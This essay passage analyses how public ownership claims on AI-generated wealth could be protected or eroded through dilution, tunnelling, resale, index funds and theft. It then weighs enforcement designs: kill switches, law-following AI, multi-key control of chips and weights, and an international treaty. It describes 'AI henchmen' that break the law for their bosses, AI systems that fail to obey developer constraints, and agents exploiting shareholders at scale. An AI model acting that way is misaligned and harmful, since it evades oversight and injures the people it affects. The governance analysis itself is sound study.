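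A controller that owned the machines might never be short of money, which supports the argument that honouring the claims would cost it almost nothing. But it would face none of the obstacles that limited these governments. Walker had to persuade enough legislators not to override him and then defend his veto in court. Orbán needed banks to transfer the securities, investors to keep lending to Hungary, and voters to re-elect him in 2014. He also had reason to avoid an open confiscation that judges in Budapest or Strasbourg might strike down, which is probably why savers got something in return and those who refused kept their accounts.

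The claims that failed are better evidence about a controller of AI than the ones that survived. If a governor and 16 legislators could halve a dividend that Alaskans had relied on for a generation, a ruler who faced no legislature or court could stop one. The Norwegian parliament's self-restraint is much weaker evidence, because its members face voters who would notice if they broke the fund's spending rule.

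Iraq came closest to controlling all enforcement, but only inside Kuwait, and it faced a coalition with far stronger armies. A holder of a decisive AI advantage could overpower those armies too, so money in London would be no safer than money at home. Kuwait's experience is more relevant to a smaller danger, that of a government or company controlling everything within one country and nothing outside it. People it dispossessed could still live on assets abroad if foreign governments took their side and the assets were physically or legally out of its reach, as Kuwait's were. A Brazilian shareholder in an American AI company would not have that protection against whoever controlled the United States, because the company, its share register and most of its data centres would be there.

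## How a claim can lose its value while the law still stands

A Brazilian who owns shares in an American AI company could also lose most of their value even if nobody seizes them. The company might issue many new shares at a low price, or do its most profitable business through another firm. She might sell too early because she needs the money. The growth might happen in companies she doesn't own shares in. None of this requires anyone to have a decisive AI advantage or the courts to stop working normally.

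### Dilution

If a company doubles its number of shares by issuing new ones to other people, someone who owned 5% of the company now owns 2.5%. This always halves the owner's share of the votes, but whether the owner also loses money depends on the price of the new shares.

Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion has a billion shares, and the public owns 50 million of them, worth $5 billion. The company sells another billion shares to investors at the market price of $100. It now has $100 billion in new cash and is worth $200 billion, so the public's 2.5% is still worth $5 billion. But if the company instead sells the new shares to its founders for $10 each, it takes in only $10 billion. Each share is then worth $55, and the public's stake falls to $2.75 billion.

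The traditional remedy is a pre-emption right, which lets existing shareholders buy new shares before anyone else, in proportion to what they already own. British and European Union law give shareholders in public companies this right by default when a company issues shares for cash. In Delaware, shareholders have it only if the company's charter says so. To stay at 5% in the $100 sale, the public would have to pay $5 billion, or about $15 per American, and many of the people the scheme was meant to help would not pay it. In the $10 sale, the public could offset its loss without paying anything, as long as it could sell its rights. A right to buy a $55 share for $10 is worth $45, so selling 50 million rights would raise $2.25 billion, which equals the public's loss.

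An anti-dilution clause goes further and gives the protected owner free shares whenever the company issues shares to others, as the Sanders bill would do for the Treasury. Suppose a company worth $100 billion raised another $100 billion at the market price, then gave the public enough free shares to keep its stake at 5%. That stake would be worth $10 billion instead of $5 billion, and the extra $5 billion would come from the other shareholders, like a 5% charge on the money raised. At the Sanders bill's 50%, the charge would be half of every dollar raised. Companies would probably borrow instead or stop selling shares, though AI developers need a great deal of money for data centres.

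Venture capital investors usually accept a narrower clause that compensates them only if the company later sells shares for less than they paid. A version for the public could apply whenever the company sold shares well below their market value. It would prevent the $10 sale to the founders and leave the company free to raise money normally. That seems the better choice for a public that mainly wants income, although its share of the votes would keep shrinking. Anthropic's plan to add shares to its fund as the company grows could also offset dilution, but only if the board agrees each time.

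### Moving profits to another company

Economists call it *tunnelling* when the people who control a company move its assets or profits to themselves. The word comes from the Czech Republic, where people pictured managers emptying newly privatised firms through an underground passage. *Tunneling* (2000), by Johnson, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, counts unfairly priced share issues as one form of it. Other forms include selling assets cheaply to a firm the controlling shareholder owns, and letting that firm take a business opportunity the company could have used itself.

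Suppose the founders of a listed AI developer own 20% of its shares and control its board. They also own all of a private robot company. The developer licenses its best model to the robot company for $1 billion a year, though other customers would have paid $11 billion. This reduces the developer's annual profit by $10 billion. The founders lose $2 billion as shareholders but gain $10 billion through the robot company, a net gain of $8 billion. If the public owned 5% of the developer, it would lose $500 million a year.

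If the founders had owned 60% of the developer, they would have gained only $4 billion from the same deal. Distributing shares in advance can therefore make tunnelling more tempting, because founders who give away shares but keep control bear less of the loss.

Johnson and his colleagues argue that much tunnelling is legal, even in rich countries with good courts. In one French case, the family that controlled SARL Peronnet set up a second company, owned only by the family, to build a warehouse and rent it to SARL Peronnet. A minority shareholder complained that SARL Peronnet could have built the warehouse itself. The court sided with the family because the arrangement had a legitimate business purpose, and did not rule on whether the rent was fair.

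A judge could at least compare that rent with what other warehouses cost. But the most advanced AI model may have no comparable product on the market, so a judge would find it much harder to say what a licence should have cost. A developer's most valuable assets are also easy to move. Engineers can copy a trained model to another company's computers and leave the original in place, so an inspection of the developer would find nothing missing.

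One safeguard is to let the other shareholders vote on any deal between a company and the people who control it. If the public's shares carry votes, the public can help block a bad deal. Since 2025, however, Delaware law has generally protected such a deal if a committee of independent directors approves it, even without a shareholder vote, unless the deal takes the company private. The public would also be safer if it owned 5% of the robot company, because it would then gain on one holding what it lost on the other. Few founders would offer that, because they would have to share businesses that do not exist yet.

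### Russia's vouchers

Russia tried to make its whole population shareholders within two years. From October 1992, every citizen could collect a voucher from a savings bank for 25 roubles, then worth about five cents. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, and holders could use it to buy shares in state enterprises at auction. By the end of January 1993, Russians had collected about 146 million vouchers, according to Lieberman and Nellis (1995) in *Russia*, a World Bank collection on the programme.

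People could also sell their vouchers. Lieberman and Nellis explain that the government allowed this because poor people could use the money and a ban would have led to a black market. Reformers also wanted some investors to buy enough vouchers to become large shareholders, who might make managers run the factories better.

For much of the first half of 1993, a voucher sold for less than $10. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), whose ideas had helped to shape the programme, calculated that all of Russian industry was worth about $5 billion at auction prices, or roughly $34 per Russian. ZIL, a maker of trucks and limousines with more than 100,000 employees, was worth $16 million at those prices.

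Buyers valued American manufacturers at about $100,000 per employee and Russian ones at about $100. Russian wages were about a tenth of Western ones, so Boycko and colleagues thought Russian firms should have been worth about a tenth as much per employee, instead of a thousandth. They concluded that buyers expected outside shareholders to lose about 99% of the firms' real value. Workers would take some of it in wages and benefits, managers would sell assets to their own businesses, and the government would take more through taxes and interference.

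When Russia's voucher programme was about to end in June 1994, The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* reported a poll in which 30% of Russians had sold their vouchers for cash, 12% had given them away, 12% had done nothing with them, and an estimated 46% had invested them. Millions of people sold their vouchers at street kiosks while shop prices were rising fast, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*.

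If insiders were going to take 99% of a factory's value, $10 might have been a fair price for a claim on the rest, so those who sold were not necessarily foolish. A ban on selling vouchers would have kept the shares in ordinary people's names without getting them any dividends. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000) had hoped that rapid privatisation would revive the economy, but they concluded in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* that it was likely to lead to massive self-dealing by managers and controlling shareholders in any country without good means of stopping it.

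The programme had also given insiders a large advantage from the start. In more than three quarters of the firms that had become joint-stock companies by July 1993, the staff chose an option that let managers and workers buy 51% of the shares cheaply. In two small surveys reported by Boycko and colleagues, insiders held between 61% and 70% of the shares on average, while outside investors held less than a fifth. Managers then bought more shares from their workers, sometimes with money borrowed from the company.

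By mid-1994 about 40 million Russians owned shares in privatised firms or investment funds. Nine years later, 22 private business groups controlled 42% of the jobs and 39% of the sales in a sample of about 1,700 large firms, according to *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005). The sample covers the largest firms in the largest industries, so the groups' share of the whole economy was probably smaller.

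Voucher sales explain only part of this concentration. Some of the most valuable resource companies went to bankers in the "loans-for-shares" auctions of the mid-1990s, in which the government let a bank run the sale and the bank awarded itself the shares. But Guriev and Rachinsky point out that most of the owners on their list did not get rich through these auctions either.

### Shares that Alaska Natives cannot sell

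Congress took the opposite approach to resale in the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971. The act ended Alaska Natives' legal claims to most of the state and, in return, gave 44 million acres and $962.5 million to corporations that they would own. The money came to about $12,000 for each of the roughly 80,000 people who enrolled. Each of them usually got 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most also got shares in a village corporation.

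Nobody could sell these shares for 20 years. As the ban neared its end, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and, with them, the land. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it at each corporation until that corporation's shareholders vote to end it. No regional corporation's shareholders have done so, and more than fifty years after the settlement Alaska Natives still own the regional corporations.

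The ban has drawbacks. Shareholders of the Bering Straits Native Corporation could not sell their shares before it filed for bankruptcy in 1986. Without a share price, it is also harder to tell whether managers are doing well. Children born after 1971 received no shares unless relatives passed some on or the shareholders voted to issue new ones. Several corporations have issued new shares, which dilutes the older shareholders. If a corporation with 10,000 equal shareholders pays out $10 million, each gets $1,000. After it adds 5,000 descendants on the same terms, the same payout gives each shareholder $667.

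Alaska's corporations had advantages that Russia's factories lacked, including working courts and owners with a strong attachment to the land. Still, a ban on sales that shareholders can later vote to lift seems well suited to AI shares. It would stop people from selling in the first few years, when they would know least about the shares' value, without binding their grandchildren to the same rule. It would not protect them against dilution or tunnelling.

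### Growth in assets the claim does not cover

Shareholders can end up with a small part of the economy even if they never sell and their companies never cheat them. Pessimists about human ownership after AGI point to Europe's landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and usually ran the government. Industry needed huge investments, so they should have profited greatly from it. Yet within two centuries industrialists were richer than they were, often without a political revolution.

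On this account, the aristocrats owned the wrong kind of capital, land, and could not easily switch to industry. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could charge a tenant farmer nearly all the surplus as rent. But he did not know what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, and he had to compete with other landlords for the mill owner's business, so the mill owner kept most of the profit. Many industrialists paid for their second factory with profits from the first, so they had little need to sell shares, and landlords had few chances to buy in.

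The pessimists expect AI to produce new kinds of assets in the same way. Some of the gains would go to newcomers instead of today's owners, perhaps including AI systems that trade on their own account. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in every round of growth, after 100 rounds they have 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of what they started with. That would take a century if a round lasted a year, but just over eight years if it lasted a month.

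This arithmetic assumes that almost all wealth turns over in every round. If the economy grows by 5% a round and the original owners miss out on 1% of the growth from their own capital, they still have about 95% of everything after 100 rounds. If the economy doubles every round instead, they have about 61%. But 1% is a very small loss. If they miss half of the growth and the economy doubles every round, their share falls to under 6% after ten rounds.

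The owners in this last case would still be about 58 times as rich as they were at the start, because the economy would be about 1,000 times as large. The pessimists accept this, and think people could live far better than they do now while owning less and less of the world. Someone who wants a claim to provide an income could be delighted with that. But the newcomers would own the other 94% and would probably have most of the influence over companies and governments. They could also bid up the price of anything in fixed supply, such as land in a pleasant city. If rents rose as fast as the whole economy, a person whose wealth had risen 58-fold would be much less able to afford them.

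The historical evidence for this argument is also mixed. Many descendants of the nobility are still rich, especially those whose families owned land that cities later grew over. Other families lost their estates to revolutions, land reform or inheritance taxes, so their losses had more to do with politics than with failing to invest in railways.

An index fund buys into new industries automatically, but this doesn't solve the problem, because it buys companies only after they join the index, and at the current price. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every company in an index worth $60 trillion, and a newcomer worth $1.5 trillion joins. With no new money, the fund has to sell a little of everything else to buy its part of the newcomer, and it ends up with about 0.98% of each company. The people who owned the newcomer before it joined keep the gain from its growth to $1.5 trillion.

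Savers in S&P 500 funds had an indirect stake in Anthropic before they could buy its shares, because the funds owned Amazon and Google, which together held 28% of the company. Index funds may therefore capture more of a private company's gain than they seem to, but the part they miss can still be large. When Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, most of the rest of the gain went to founders, employees and private investors.

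A scheme that keeps adding companies loses less of its value than a single gift of shares. The Sanders bill would add companies this way if it taxed each new AI company that reached its revenue threshold, well before most index funds could buy the company's shares. Taxes on all capital income would reach new assets even sooner, but the state would have to keep collecting them. Owners would also keep more of the gains if AI systems worked faithfully for them, because less would go to the systems themselves or to managers who understood the business better than the owners did.

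### Proving what one owns

Owners can defend a claim only if they can find out what is happening to it, and some people worry that AI will make this much harder. A thief who broke into an owner's home network could replace everything on her screen with convincing fakes. Her broker's app would show her shares as worthless, and invented news reports and videos would explain the crash. She might sell for almost nothing or give up on the shares.

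A company could use confusion more subtly by buying out small shareholders at a low price through a firm that its main shareholders own. The law in most rich countries restricts such deals, but someone has to notice the deal and convince a court.

The scenario with the thief is frightening but fairly easy to limit. A fake on one person's phone does not change the share register, and she could ring a friend who owned the same shares to check. Fakes that fool people authorised to move money are more serious. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of his colleagues. A fake of a shareholder could give instructions to a broker in the same way. Recording shares on a blockchain would preserve the history of every transfer, but it could not show whether the owner or a thief with her password had approved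 it.

Shares that nobody can sell for years are easier to protect, because almost any transfer would look suspicious. For other shares, the registrar could keep copies of the register with several independent institutions and impose a waiting period before large transfers. Pension funds that hold the same shares as the public would probably notice a missing dividend and sue, but not if a thief emptied one small account. Someone whose stake was worth $436, as in the earlier example of a tenth of Anthropic, would be very unlikely to pay a lawyer $500 to investigate a theft, so a public body would have to do it.

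## Whether enforcement can be distributed along with ownership

Pre-emption rights, bans on resale and well-kept registers protect shareholders only while courts will back them, so they would be useless against anyone who controlled all enforcement. Several writers therefore want to distribute some of the means of enforcement along with the assets, so that no one ever controls all of them.

### From philanthropy to kill switches

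Trammell and Ho rank philanthropy last, below basic income, state funds and individual shares, because it gives ordinary people no control over capital. In their version, the owners of the robots need one another's cooperation, and each happens to insist that the others give money to the public every year. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such payments, which could end if the owners fell out or struck a new bargain. Universal basic capital with kill switches ranks first. Every citizen would own some valuable equipment, fitted with a device that lets the owner direct it, shut it down or destroy it.

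Trammell and Ho compare this to a strike. Workers can stop production by staying at home, and once robots do all the work, citizens could stop production by switching off their robots.

Suppose a citizen is entitled to the output of a machine that earns $50,000 a year. If she has only a share certificate, a controller can stop paying her and keep the $50,000. If she can shut the machine down, refusing to pay her would leave the controller with nothing, so the controller would do better to pay her $30,000 and keep $20,000. If she can also direct the machine, she can have it grow food or generate electricity for herself, even if the controller objects. She would then get close to $50,000 in value without the controller's cooperation, compared with nothing if she had only the certificate.

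An owner's power to shut down a machine is worth less if the controller can replace the machine quickly. If building another takes a month, shutting it down costs the controller only about $4,200 in lost output, plus the price of the new machine. The power to direct the machine is more useful, but the owner still needs land, spare parts and some way to stop armed robots from taking it. The controller could also threaten owners into giving up their off switches, one household at a time.

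Trammell and Ho admit that the idea carries "immense risks" if people could destroy critical infrastructure. If 300 million people had switches and one in a million used theirs maliciously, 300 machines would stop. A country could easily tolerate that if each switch controlled one household's robot, but not if each controlled part of the power grid. They also mention the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects even people without guns from an oppressive state. The comparison is apt but may put off as many people as it persuades.

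They suggest that a state could install the switches faster, and perhaps more cheaply, than millions of small shareholders who each had to ask for one. But if the state itself might become the controller, it would be installing the devices meant to restrain it.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Another approach is to build AI systems that won't help anyone rob their owners. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, above all in government, should serve their bosses only within the law. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this helps their bosses and the henchmen expect to get away with it.

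Law-following agents would bring back some of the resistance that a would-be dictator escapes by replacing soldiers and officials with machines. O'Keefe and colleagues think design matters more for machines than for people, because a human official who breaks the law risks prison or a lawsuit and an AI agent risks neither. They imagine a prison warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine until the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but under current American law he might have nobody to sue if an AI agent ran the prison. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025, and few disputed that the threat of lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

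The same design could protect property ownership. Suppose AI agents keep the share register of an AI developer, and a president orders them to delete 100 million shareholders from it. Law-following agents would look for a statute or court judgment that allowed this, find none, and refuse. If the president then ordered the police's AI systems to seize the register, they would refuse too.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to get such agents into use. A government could test every agent before giving it a sensitive job and reject those that score badly. Chip makers could build chips that run only certified agents. Courts could cancel orders from AI henchmen, much as they already set aside unlawful decisions by government agencies.

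The main weakness is that a ruler who controls the legislature can make confiscation legal, and law-following agents would then carry it out more reliably than people would. Hungary's parliament passed a law for each stage of the country's pension takeover, so law-following agents would probably have processed the transfers. An American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether agents could be required to disregard those interpretations. They also worry that one district judge might be able to change how every agent behaved, which would put great pressure on judges.

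Supporters can reply that passing a law takes time and happens in public, which gives opponents a chance to organise. Countries could also protect the public's AI shares in their constitutions, as Alaska did with its fund's principal, so that an ordinary majority could not cancel them. For real constitutional crises, O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion that military AI systems should leave the matter to human soldiers, which would work only while an army still had enough soldiers. Law-following AI seems to be a good defence against a sudden coup but a poor one against a ruler who wins over the legislature first.

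Enforcement also depends on AI systems obeying the constraints their developers give them. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to guarantee this, and that the training methods of 2025 often failed. Even perfect obedience might not be enough, because legislators wrote the laws with people in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but damaging when AI systems take them at great speed and scale. For example, a company's AI agents might contact millions of small shareholders, each in the week they most needed cash, and buy their shares cheaply without breaking any law.

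### Shared authority over chips and models

Developers could also make a system that does nothing important until several people agree. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two AI developers, each afraid that the other will take reckless risks. Each might give the other some control over how it uses its technology in exchange for the same. The simplest version is a computer that needs passwords from two people.

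*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) extends the idea to AI chips, which would start a job only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. It compares this to nuclear weapon locks that require more than one authorised person to open.

Several parties can also share authority over a finished model. Nobody can run a model without its weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes giving each party a different part of the weights, or encrypting the model so that nobody can read its results without every party's key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that encrypt the weights during training. The developer could test its model on those chips but not use it elsewhere until an oversight body, or several parties together, released a key.

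Key-holders could use the mechanisms in these proposals to protect dividends, though none of the proposals is mainly about dividends. Each month, the key-holders might check that the developer had paid the public before renewing its permission to run its data centres.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) connects control to income more directly. Many participants would train and run a model together, and none would ever hold all of its weights. Since nobody could leave with the whole model, the group could charge customers for access and divide the revenue. The design assumes that the work needs far more computing power than any participant or hostile coalition can supply. This assumption might hold for a thousand medium-sized firms, but not for a controller that owned most of the world's data centres.

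Shared authority has a serious drawback. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that it could "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto. If ten parties must all agree, any one of them can demand a larger share of the profits or block a useful medical project. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also cites the researcher Lennart Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from buying the chips. Whoever directs the enforcement machinery can also change its purpose. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the cloud companies that can enforce a government's export controls could, under different management, police a shared pool of computing power for its members.

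Requiring a majority instead of unanimity would stop a single party from using a veto to extract concessions from the others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also recommends keeping a tamper-evident record of every use of these powers and letting the rules expire unless the parties renew them. Expiry is a sensible protection against abuse, but it would endanger the public's claims, because a controller could wait for the rules to lapse.

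### An example with ten key-holders

Suppose ten people hold keys to an AI developer's data centres, and anyone who wants to redirect the machines needs six of the keys. A would-be controller tries to bribe, threaten or replace the key-holders. If it has a 30% chance of capturing each one, and each attempt is independent of the others, its chance of capturing exactly *k* of them is:

(number of ways to choose *k* people from 10) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ

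The results for six through ten add up to about 5%. If one person had sole authority, the would-be controller's chance would be 30%.

| Chance of capturing any one key-holder | Chance of capturing at least six of ten |
|---|---|
| 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 85% |

Sharing authority helps a great deal when each key-holder is hard to capture, but it makes things worse when each is easy to capture. If each has a 70% chance of being captured, for example, the public would be safer with a single key-holder.

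These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. If all ten key-holders live in the same country, its government could pass a law ordering them to hand over their keys. If that is the only danger and its probability is 30%, the would-be controller has a 30% chance of getting all ten keys, the same as if there were only one key-holder.

A mixture of dangers is more realistic. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a law and, if it doesn't pass, a 12.5% chance of capturing each key-holder separately. Each person's overall risk is still 30%, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the chance of losing six or more keys rises from 5% to about 20%. Appointing another ninety key-holders in the same country and requiring sixty keys would leave it at about 20%, because the law would apply to them too. Choosing ten people with different governments, employers and sources of income would help much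 more.

A controller's chance of success also depends on whether the machines run or stop by default. If they keep running until six of the ten key-holders vote to stop them, a controller can prevent a shutdown by capturing five. Its chance of doing so rises to 15%, assuming each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success. If the machines stop unless six key-holders renew their permission, the controller needs to capture six. But then any five key-holders can halt the machines by refusing, whether to defend the public or to blackmail it.

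### Assets in several armed states

Key-holders are hardest to capture together if they live under different governments, each with its own police and army. Kuwait's foreign assets survived the Iraqi occupation for much the same reason. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the idea to AI in a draft treaty that distributes both ownership and the means of enforcing it.

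The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would ban training the most advanced models outside the project. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that agreed not to train such models themselves. Half of that would be divided equally among the countries and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. If every country qualified, India would get a little over 0.9% of the project without paying for it, whereas the Sanders bill would give Indians nothing.

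Votes would be based on ownership, so the United States could decide most matters alone. The most important decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would take at least six founders.

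If an American president seized the data centres on American soil, he would have half the machines, and the other founders could switch them off or refuse to unlock the weights. Even if the switches failed, he would have lost the half that was abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that AI developers have doubled the computing power they use for their largest training runs about every six months. At that rate, losing half the machines would set him back by roughly six months, which might give the other founders time to respond but would not stop him permanently.

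A country with a decisive AI advantage could take the foreign data centres by force. The best reply is that the arrangement is supposed to prevent any country from gaining such an advantage. A host country could also disable the machines before it lost them, so it would not have to win a war. But most of the founders rely heavily on the United States for their defence, so one American threat could sway several at once. Adding India or Brazil would make the group more independent but agreement harder to reach. China could join later, but Forethought leaves it out as a founder because it presumes the United States would refuse.

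The arrangement would protect governments from one another better than it would protect citizens from their own governments. The German government, for example, would hold Germany's part of the project and decide who received the income. If the founders agreed to keep everything, they would together be the controller. To protect citizens too, the treaty could put some of the shares in their own names and give some of the keys to courts or to bodies that citizens elect separately.

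The proposal takes much of its design from Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to own communications satellites together. The United States initially owned about 61% of it and in 1971 accepted a limit of 40% on its votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as proof that countries can jointly build a strategically important technology. It also shows that a dominant country will sometimes accept less control in exchange for partners. But satellites never gave the United States the power to ignore those partners, so Intelsat never had to survive a member gaining the kind of decisive advantage that AI might provide.

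### What people have built and tested

Shared control of an AI model has worked in one small test. The British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) wanted to test an Anthropic model on secret biology questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights secret. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, put the model and the questions in a protected area of a computer where neither side could see the other's secrets. Each side could approve or refuse any computation. The evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in place, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). This is good evidence that a company and a government can share control of a short test when both want it to succeed. Neither was trying to take control from the other, so the test provides little evidence about what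 would happen if one tried.

Tools for monitoring data centres are more developed than tools for restraining their owners. Ansari assesses 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and electricity meters can reveal a large data centre. But as of April 2026, nobody had built a prototype of a system that would require several parties to approve a training run.

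The other proposals are at an even earlier stage. O'Keefe and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading AI companies were already instructing their agents to follow the law, but a company can delete the instructions it writes. Trammell and Ho offer kill switches mainly to illustrate a principle. Forethought published its treaty as unfinished work, and its author did not plan to continue that line of research.

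### Agreeing before anyone has won

All of these protections have to be in place before there is a controller. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that measure and limit their own use, and that spreading those chips widely enough would take another four years. If the firms had started in April 2026, the process would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Protecting weights against the most capable governments could also take many years, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

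*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the countries that make the latest AI chips could jointly require shared control to be built into every new one. They can do this only while they make all of them, and that opportunity may pass before the new hardware is in place. Ansari expects chip production to become less concentrated over roughly the same period that the hardware would take to develop and spread. Meanwhile, someone might gain a decisive advantage using the ordinary chips already in data centres.

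The countries and companies best able to install these protections have the least reason to want them. Suppose AI will produce benefits worth 100, and whoever wins the race gets everything. A treaty based on Forethought's plan would give the United States 52. If American leaders think they have a 40% chance of winning, they can expect 40 from racing and should sign, but if they think their chance is 70%, they can expect 70 and should refuse.

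Fear of a disaster makes agreement easier. Suppose the race has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves everybody with nothing. A country with a 60% chance of winning if there is no disaster can then expect only 48 of the 100, so it should sign. With a 70% chance, it can still expect 56 and should refuse. Rivals may also be too confident to agree. If the United States and China each believed they had a 60% chance of winning, and neither feared a disaster, no division of the 100 could satisfy both.

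These calculations favour signing early, while nobody knows who will win. But leaders may not take the danger seriously until the technology is close, and by then they may have a good idea of who is ahead. Forethought thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders come to believe that AI is about to improve extremely fast, but doubts that they will.

Countries that are behind in AI can give the leader reasons to share control. In Forethought's plan, they would form a coalition before approaching Washington. They could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold the machines that chip factories need. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more dangerous threat. A country with a strong army that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to attack while it still has the advantage.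 This is the problem Powell described, in which the rising side cannot credibly promise restraint. The leader's promise would be easier to believe if chips enforced the agreed limits and changing those limits required signatures from most member countries. A leader that feared an attack would then have a selfish reason to share control.

Countries could also install the hardware first and agree on the rules later. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can enforce whatever rules the parties choose. A government might accept this before it was ready to share any profits. But someone would need the authority to approve the first set of rules, so the governments would have to settle the hardest question at the start, which is who gets that authority.

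Forethought's draft treaty is an interim agreement whose members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Power could well have shifted by then. The smaller founders could insist on keeping their shares if the kill switches and divided weights still worked, but they would be relying on the goodwill of the United States if it had found a way to do without them.
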